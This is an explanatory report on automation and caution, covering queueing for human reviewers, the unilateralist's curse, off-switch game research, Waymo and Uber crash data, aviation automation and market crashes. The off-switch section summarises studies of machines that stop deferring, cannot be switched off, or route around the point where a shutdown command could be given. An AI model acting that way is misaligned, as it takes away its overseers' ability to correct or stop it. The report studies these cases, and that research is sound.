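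In the model, a person may respond slowly for two reasons. Their boundaries may be widely spaced, which researchers interpret as caution, or they may take in evidence slowly because the task is hard. Only the wider boundaries make responses more accurate in exchange for the extra time. People can sometimes improve both speed and accuracy. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* describes an experiment in which the prospect of a reward had this effect.

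### When the reviewer is busy

Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but that cost rises when many machines send cases to the same person. Suppose one reviewer clears 12 requests a minute on average, and requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a minute. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean wait from sending a request to getting an answer is

$$\frac{1}{12-\lambda} \text{ minutes}$$

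When requests rise 15%, from 10 to 11.5 a minute, the wait quadruples from half a minute to two minutes. The reviewer still has spare time at 11.5 requests a minute but can't save it for later, so each burst of requests leaves a backlog that takes a long time to clear.

Each request also delays the ones behind it. The last column of the table gives the total delay that one more request adds, including its own wait.

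| Requests per minute | Mean wait | Total delay added by one more request |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 11 | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| 11.5 | 2 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 12 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A machine that accounts for only its own wait will therefore send requests too often when the queue is nearly full. At 11.5 requests a minute, it would count its own two-minute delay but leave out the 46 minutes of delay it causes others.

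Another assumption of the model, that requests arrive independently, often fails because one unusual event can make many machines hesitate at once. When a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, for example, driverless cars flooded their remote staff with requests. If requests jump to 30 a minute for ten minutes, the reviewer falls behind by 18 a minute. At the end of the ten minutes, 180 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 15 minutes. If requests then return to 10 a minute, the backlog shrinks by two a minute and takes an hour and a half to clear.

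Extra reviewers help, particularly if they share a queue. Two reviewers who share a queue of 20 requests a minute answer in about 16 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds if each has a separate queue of 10 a minute. The machines could also hand over fewer cases as the queue grows. If a minute's delay counts as 10 on the scale where an error counts as 100, a two-minute wait raises the handover threshold from 7% to 27%, even before counting the delay to others. But the machines would then act alone on riskier cases during an emergency, when their estimates of their own reliability may be least accurate.

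### When any one of several can act

The right amount of hesitation also depends on how many others can take the same step. Suppose five laboratories consider publishing a dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five hold back is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem they call the *unilateralist's curse*. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides what happens. This can cause harm even if everyone wants the best for the group and is as likely to underestimate the benefits as to overestimate them. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people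 could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

A sensible member of such a group would demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the true value of an initiative and the errors in people's estimates both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. With two possible actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

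When any one member can block a step, the problem reverses. If each of five committee members has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good proposal, it fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Adding people or programs that can each stop an action therefore makes a system more cautious, even if none of them becomes more cautious.

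The 41% figure depends on the errors being independent. Five copies of one program that always make the same errors would act wrongly only 10% of the time, but all five would do so together. With five independent deciders, requiring a second member to agree lowers the chance of wrongly acting from 41% to about 8%. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good initiative, the group still approves it more than 99.9% of the time under this rule. The rule would not help with identical copies, because the second copy would make the same error as the first.

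Another remedy is to give one member the decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 draft) gives the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest person decide, which would bring the risk back to 10%. Under the draft's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", the other members would follow the decision without having to change their minds.

Critics doubt that people should hold back as a general rule. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the belief that the curse affects every kind of decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues agree that fully rational decision-makers would avoid it by raising their thresholds for acting, but doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. It usually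 requires an estimate of how many others could act, which someone like Austin would have struggled to make. The arithmetic behind the curse is sound, but it does not establish that most groups act too readily, since customs, laws and fear of blame may already hold people back.

### Doubt about what people want

So far, we have assumed that the decision-maker knows how good or bad each outcome would be. A machine acting for someone else may lack this information. It could have a hotel's exact price and location and still be unable to tell whether its user would want to stay there. The user can settle that question, even if more facts about the hotel would not.

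*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of doubt to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. It aims to maximise $U$ but doesn't know what it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

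*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she declines, which is worth 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

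When acting looks worthwhile on average, the gain from asking is the harm it avoids:

$$\text{gain from asking} = \Pr(U<0)\times \text{average harm when } U<0$$

For Alice's hotel, the gain from asking is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The gain is never negative, so a robot has no reason to avoid asking if it always gets the right answer and asking takes no time or effort. But the gain shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

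A gain of half a unit disappears if the question is even a slight nuisance to Alice. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three assumptions behind the result: giving feedback is no burden, the human is rational, and the game is played only once. Small changes to any of the three can make a machine stop deferring. In the paper's title, CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, and a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.

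Asking is also less useful when the answer may be wrong. Neth imagines that Rob sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" or "no" as "yes". By a short calculation, asking remains better in the first hotel example until Rob mishears about 31% of the time, but in the second the limit is only about 1.2%. For the same reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not give a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone in a driverless car. They conclude that a machine overconfident about what people want will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

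Deferring can also waste information the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and her assistant has information about which of the two a piece of code suits. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
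|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an expected value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, she can choose correctly every time, and the expected value is 2. A handover therefore works best when the assistant also passes on the relevant information. But Garber and colleagues find that when messages are limited, more communication can lead an optimal assistant to defer less.

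Other machines can also weaken a machine's incentive to defer. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines still defer when several of them interact. If each expects the others to act without asking, it may lose an advantage by waiting for approval, so machines that would defer when alone may all act without waiting.

A more basic objection is that the result depends on the machine's *prior*, meaning the human preferences it considers possible and how likely it thinks each one is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer reverses a sign by mistake. Shutting down is worth 0. Continuing is really worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants, but the faulty machine calculates 2 or 54. The machine is uncertain about the person's wishes, as it should be under the theory, but it calculates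 that continuing is better either way, so no instruction can make it stop.

Carey assumes a 10% chance of this programming error and an even chance of each preference. The machine then causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases. This is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain of 2. If the programmers instead make the machine obey every shutdown command, whatever it has calculated, the person can achieve an average value of 0.9.

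An off switch is there for cases where something else has already gone wrong. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* rightly notes that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, but Carey argues that the switch should depend on one small, verified piece of code, because an entire model of human preferences is much harder to get right. This design seems safer, but it also has a weakness. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty machine obeys every shutdown command it receives but finds a route that avoids the point where the person could give one.

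## How do driverless cars and human drivers differ in their crashes and their caution?

Driving gives the largest direct comparison between people and machines doing the same job. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Companies that run such cars must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, which few competitors do, so nearly all the evidence on crash rates is about Waymo.

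### Waymo's crashes by type

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the same areas. Its own cars had 0.67, or 82% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is the least certain because, by a rough calculation, it is based on only 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58.

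All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
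| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars almost never have single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road. Injury crashes at intersections, the most common type for human drivers, are nearly as rare. Front-to-rear injury crashes are only about half as frequent as expected from human drivers, so they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. The driver in front often can't prevent such a crash, though the driver behind usually can. The table doesn't show whether Waymo's cars were in front or behind, but other studies do.

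### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo counts 100 injury crashes for every 68 on record. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in the dense parts of a city.

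The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's cars mostly collide with other people's vehicles, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. Comparing them with crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

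The adjustment for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this adjustment.

### An insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They judged that only 22% met this standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

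Driverless Waymos had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The study is a preprint, and its judgements about what people would report are subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

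Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

The San Francisco result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Adjusting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. The same adjustment closes almost the whole gap between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so most of the remaining difference in San Francisco is probably due to geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself.

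Waymo's benchmark matches where its cars drive better than the institute's does, but it depends more on modelling. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer by the institute's, though the institute's figure comes from only five Waymo crashes.

### Which car hits the other?

Teoh and colleagues also found that, in crashes between two vehicles, driverless Waymos ran into the car ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers do.

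Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often than cars with human drivers, though with so few crashes the true difference could be anywhere from 65% less often to 3% more often. A common worry is that cautious cars brake unexpectedly and other drivers run into them. If this happened often, Waymo's cars would be struck from behind more often than human-driven cars, so the data show no sign of a large problem, though a small one is still possible.

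Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the same question without using mileage, so the study could include other companies. It used the ratio of striking to struck cars in rear-end crashes, which is 1 for human drivers as a whole because every two-car rear-end crash has one of each. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121.

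Jang notes that abrupt braking would distort this ratio by causing driverless cars to be hit more often. The distortion would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Even if abrupt braking doubled the number of these hits, the ratio without this effect would be only about 0.24.

Driverless cars were also much more likely to be standing still when a crash happened. In sideswipes between cars going the same way, 65% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. When two cars were crossing paths at an intersection, the figures were 20% and 0.4%. This could mean that driverless cars stop in time to make a collision less severe, or that they stop where other drivers don't expect it. Jang's data can't show which explanation is right.

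Jang's comparison also shows only which types of crash are common among driverless cars, not how often the cars crash. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes, and without them the ratio is too uncertain to support many conclusions about the other companies. A language model sorted the crashes using descriptions that the companies had written. In 26 cases the physical evidence indicated that the driverless car did the striking, but the model's classification matched that evidence in only 7. Jang therefore based the rear-end ratio on separate records of where the cars made contact. Those records come from the same federal files that Teoh and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent.

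### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title that this sets the bar too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating human drivers doesn't make a car "safe", and they distinguish between how people actually drive and how well they could drive. The average human crash rate is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic, but it is much less useful for judging whether a sober, attentive driver would be safer in a Waymo. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

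Waymo has fewer injury claims than human drivers, and its newer cars explain very little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

Empty cars have a larger effect on injury counts. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang finds that a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones cause injuries, and attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars. Fewer injuries are a benefit, but this part of the reduction isn't due to better driving. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so the 82% fall in crashes that set off an airbag is better evidence that Waymo's cars avoid serious collisions.

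Waymo publishes no separate comparison of deaths because it has not driven enough miles. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in the 50 million miles of that study, but average human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

### Uber's one-second delay

Engineers choose how readily a driverless car brakes. Setting it to brake more readily leads to fewer failures to brake (misses) but more needless emergency stops (false alarms).

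On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did and when in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

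| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The software switched several times between classing her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second delay began |
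| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The human operator took the wheel |

The software had detected the woman early enough to stop, but it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of her movement. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

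The one-second delay, which Uber called "action suppression", applied whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard or sudden braking. During that second, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to hazards that didn't exist. If the strongest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

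The delay was meant to give the system time to gather more evidence or the operator time to take over, but it was poorly suited to both. At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in a second. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the delay began, and she had been looking away from the road.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking firmly as soon as the software recognised the emergency, without the one-second delay, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 20 and 25 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have made little difference, and the earlier failure to predict her path mattered more.

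Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. The company also removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Its original concern about false alarms could still have been justified at 45 mph, where an unnecessary emergency stop is more dangerous.

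### Robots that freeze

Too much caution can stop a machine from moving at all. In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot in a crowd calculates that every path is unsafe and stands still. Suppose a robot estimates that each of ten nearby people has an independent 10% chance of stepping into its path. The chance that the path stays clear is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so a robot programmed to require near-certainty will not move.

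Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movements more accurately would not solve the problem. The robot plans as if people won't react to it, but people make room for one another. Their solution was to predict how the robot and the people would adjust to each other. Drivers rely on the same kind of cooperation when they edge into a busy lane and expect someone to let them in.

Freezing is a more serious problem for a driverless car than for a robot in a corridor, because a stopped car can block a street. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that their choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.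 The power cut caused a surge in these requests, which created a queue of the kind calculated earlier and left some cars waiting in streets that were already congested.

Waymo suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they worked during smaller power cuts. It has since given the cars more information about outages so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively".

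The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects to how the cars waited. He says a car arguably isn't fully automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to release them in a particular order, which would be difficult for a system that handles each car separately. Smith already suspected poor management of the requests when Waymo published its explanation, which partly supports him.

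Waymo has not said how many requests its cars sent or how long they waited, so it is impossible to tell whether the confirmations prevented any crashes.

### More assertive driving

Waymo had begun to make its cars less hesitant before the power cut. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, told her that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco. One passenger had previously avoided taking Waymos downtown because a car had once waited several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle.

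Some of the new behaviour breaks traffic rules. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck. This resembles the well-meant violations people commit to get a job done, except that the company approved it in advance.

Other incidents are harder to explain as sensible compromises. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, and a pedestrian said a car accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Waymo would not discuss specific incidents, so it isn't clear whether the more assertive settings caused them or they were ordinary mistakes.

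Waymo's successive data releases show no increase in crashes as the company introduced assertive driving. Crashes should have increased if driving that way were much more dangerous. The first row of the table gives the figure Waymo was reporting when Bindley's article appeared, and the second comes from Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

| Data published | Miles covered | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
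|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2025 | about 100 million | 91% | – |
| Through March 2026 | over 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| Through June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% |

Each release combines the new miles with all the earlier ones, which can hide a recent change. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives a rough figure for the new miles alone. In those 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 28 injury crashes, compared with about 160 expected from the benchmark, again a reduction of just over 80%.

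Over a longer period, Waymo's rate of airbag crashes fell from about 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. An example on the company's safety page gives 34 such crashes in the fleet's first 71.1 million miles. Subtracting those from the latest total leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of assertive driving. Waymo introduced the change through a series of software updates, which probably also improved other parts of the system, and it hasn't published a date for the change. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, warns insurers that each software release changes the risk. Waymo also expanded its Bay Area service, began driving to more airports and added Atlanta to its analysis, so the mix of streets changed. There are also too few serious-injury crashes to reveal a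 modest change, since one more would lower the latest percentage by nearly two points.

A clean test would randomly assign cars to the cautious or assertive version and run both on the same streets during the same weeks. It would also count near misses, traffic violations and blocked traffic, which the crash figures leave out. The published data suggest that a large increase in injury crashes is unlikely, but they can't show that assertiveness made the cars safer.

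### School buses and the people behind the cars

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to be cautious around school buses. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes by Waymos and Atlanta's schools nine. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision.

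Waymo said it had finished updating the software by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

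This shows that the fix didn't eliminate the problem, though it may have had some effect. Most incidents could occur after the update simply because that period was longer or the cars were driving more miles. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March, but citations depend on someone recording and reporting the violation.

Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would require figures on how often each group met a stopped bus, and nobody has published them.

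Human drivers have to change the habits behind their violations one by one, while a single update can correct an error shared by every Waymo. If the update is inadequate, all of them remain at risk.

In at least one case, a driverless car passed a stopped school bus after a person gave it the wrong answer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings about the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus.

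The car's uncertainty was useful here because it led to a question about the fact that mattered. The car had stopped correctly, but the handover led to a violation. The preliminary findings concern a single incident, so they don't show how often remote staff make such errors or how many of the other violations involved remote staff. But they do mean that Waymo's record depends partly on its remote staff.

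On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph before contact. By the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If the model is right, the car's fast reaction made the collision much less severe. NHTSA is also examining how the car behaved before the child appeared, including whether it drove appropriately near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard nearby might already have slowed down.

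## Has faster, less hesitant automation made aircraft, markets and weapons safer?

For decades, aircraft, stock markets and air defences have used automation that acts within seconds, with mixed results. It has pulled fighter jets out of dives that would have killed their pilots, but it has also pushed two airliners into fatal dives and cost a trading firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The table compares eight cases.

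| Case | What was sensed | Who or what decided | Time available | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground-avoidance system | Flight path, compared with a terrain map | Software | A few seconds | Yes, the pilot can override it |
| Überlingen collision, 2002 | Positions of two aircraft | Two crews, one following software and one a controller | 36 seconds | Yes, until the last few seconds |
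| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | One faulty sensor | Software, repeatedly | About 12 and 6 minutes | Yes, if the crew found the cause in time |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Prices and trading volume | Many trading programs | About 13 minutes | Partly, as exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Customers' orders | Software | 45 minutes | Mostly not |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Radar track and radio signals | The captain | Under 4 minutes | No |
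| Patriot and a British jet, 2003 | Radar track | Software classified it, and the crew fired | About a minute | No |
| Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | Satellite signals | A duty officer | Minutes | His report could be, but a nuclear launch could not |

### Aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, lost their bearings or become fixated on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

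Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of lives saved, 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16, according to DefenceTalk. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, and with them nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

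Counting a save means judging what the pilot would have done without the system. There is little doubt in one case that Edwards AFB describes, because the trainee had lost consciousness under high g-force. The judgement is less certain for a conscious pilot, such as the first one saved, who was diving to attack a ground target. Both counts also come from organisations that developed the system. Crash rates per flying hour before and after 2014 would be better evidence, because they would include any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

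Auto GCAS reacts quickly, but it also waits as long as it can. Air Combat Command lists, among the system's design rules, that it should activate only when needed to avoid a collision. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so needless interruptions would be dangerous in combat and would tempt pilots to switch the system off. The system can wait because it is fast. An aircraft diving at 200 metres per second loses 400 metres of height in the two seconds a person takes to notice and react. Software that reacts almost at once can wait those two seconds for the pilot to pull up, so it can have fewer false alarms without more misses. Uber's one-second delay, by contrast, used up time the car needed to brake.

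Airliners carry different software, called TCAS, which tells the crews of two converging aircraft what to do but leaves the flying to them. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, covering two workstations alone and without some of his usual warning equipment, noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS gave its instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

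The controller did not know which instructions the crews had received from TCAS, and the rules of the time were unclear about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way 17 months earlier. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller gives the opposite instruction.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX would have been wrong to follow the automation. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor was faulty. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another sensor failed. The two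 crashes killed 346 people.

The two crews that crashed could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, as another Lion Air crew had done the day before the first crash. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Boeing had not explained the new software well to pilots. They also cite a US investigation that found the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. Both crews faced several alarms at once and had to work out the cause while the aircraft kept diving.

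Boeing's revised MCAS software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the sensors indicate a steep climb, and never too strongly for the pilots to counter. These changes make the software more hesitant, and it will not help if the aircraft really is climbing too steeply while one sensor is broken. This is probably a good trade-off, because pilots can usually deal with a steep climb themselves.

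### Markets

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to a report by the two American market regulators, the trouble started at 2:32 p.m., when an investment firm began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm had set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

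The program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-speed trading firms were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. Economists still dispute how much the sale contributed to the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later concluded that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

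At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose when trading resumed. Meanwhile, some individual shares had sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no such pause on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the two regulators, later found that a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program no longer counted the shares it bought or sold, so it kept trading after it had filled the orders it was given.

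Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became about 4 million trades. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, and the exchanges agreed to cancel its trades in only six stocks. Staff had far longer to intervene than the crews at Überlingen, but did not know what was wrong. An automatic limit on Knight's total position could have stopped the trading without anyone having to find the cause.

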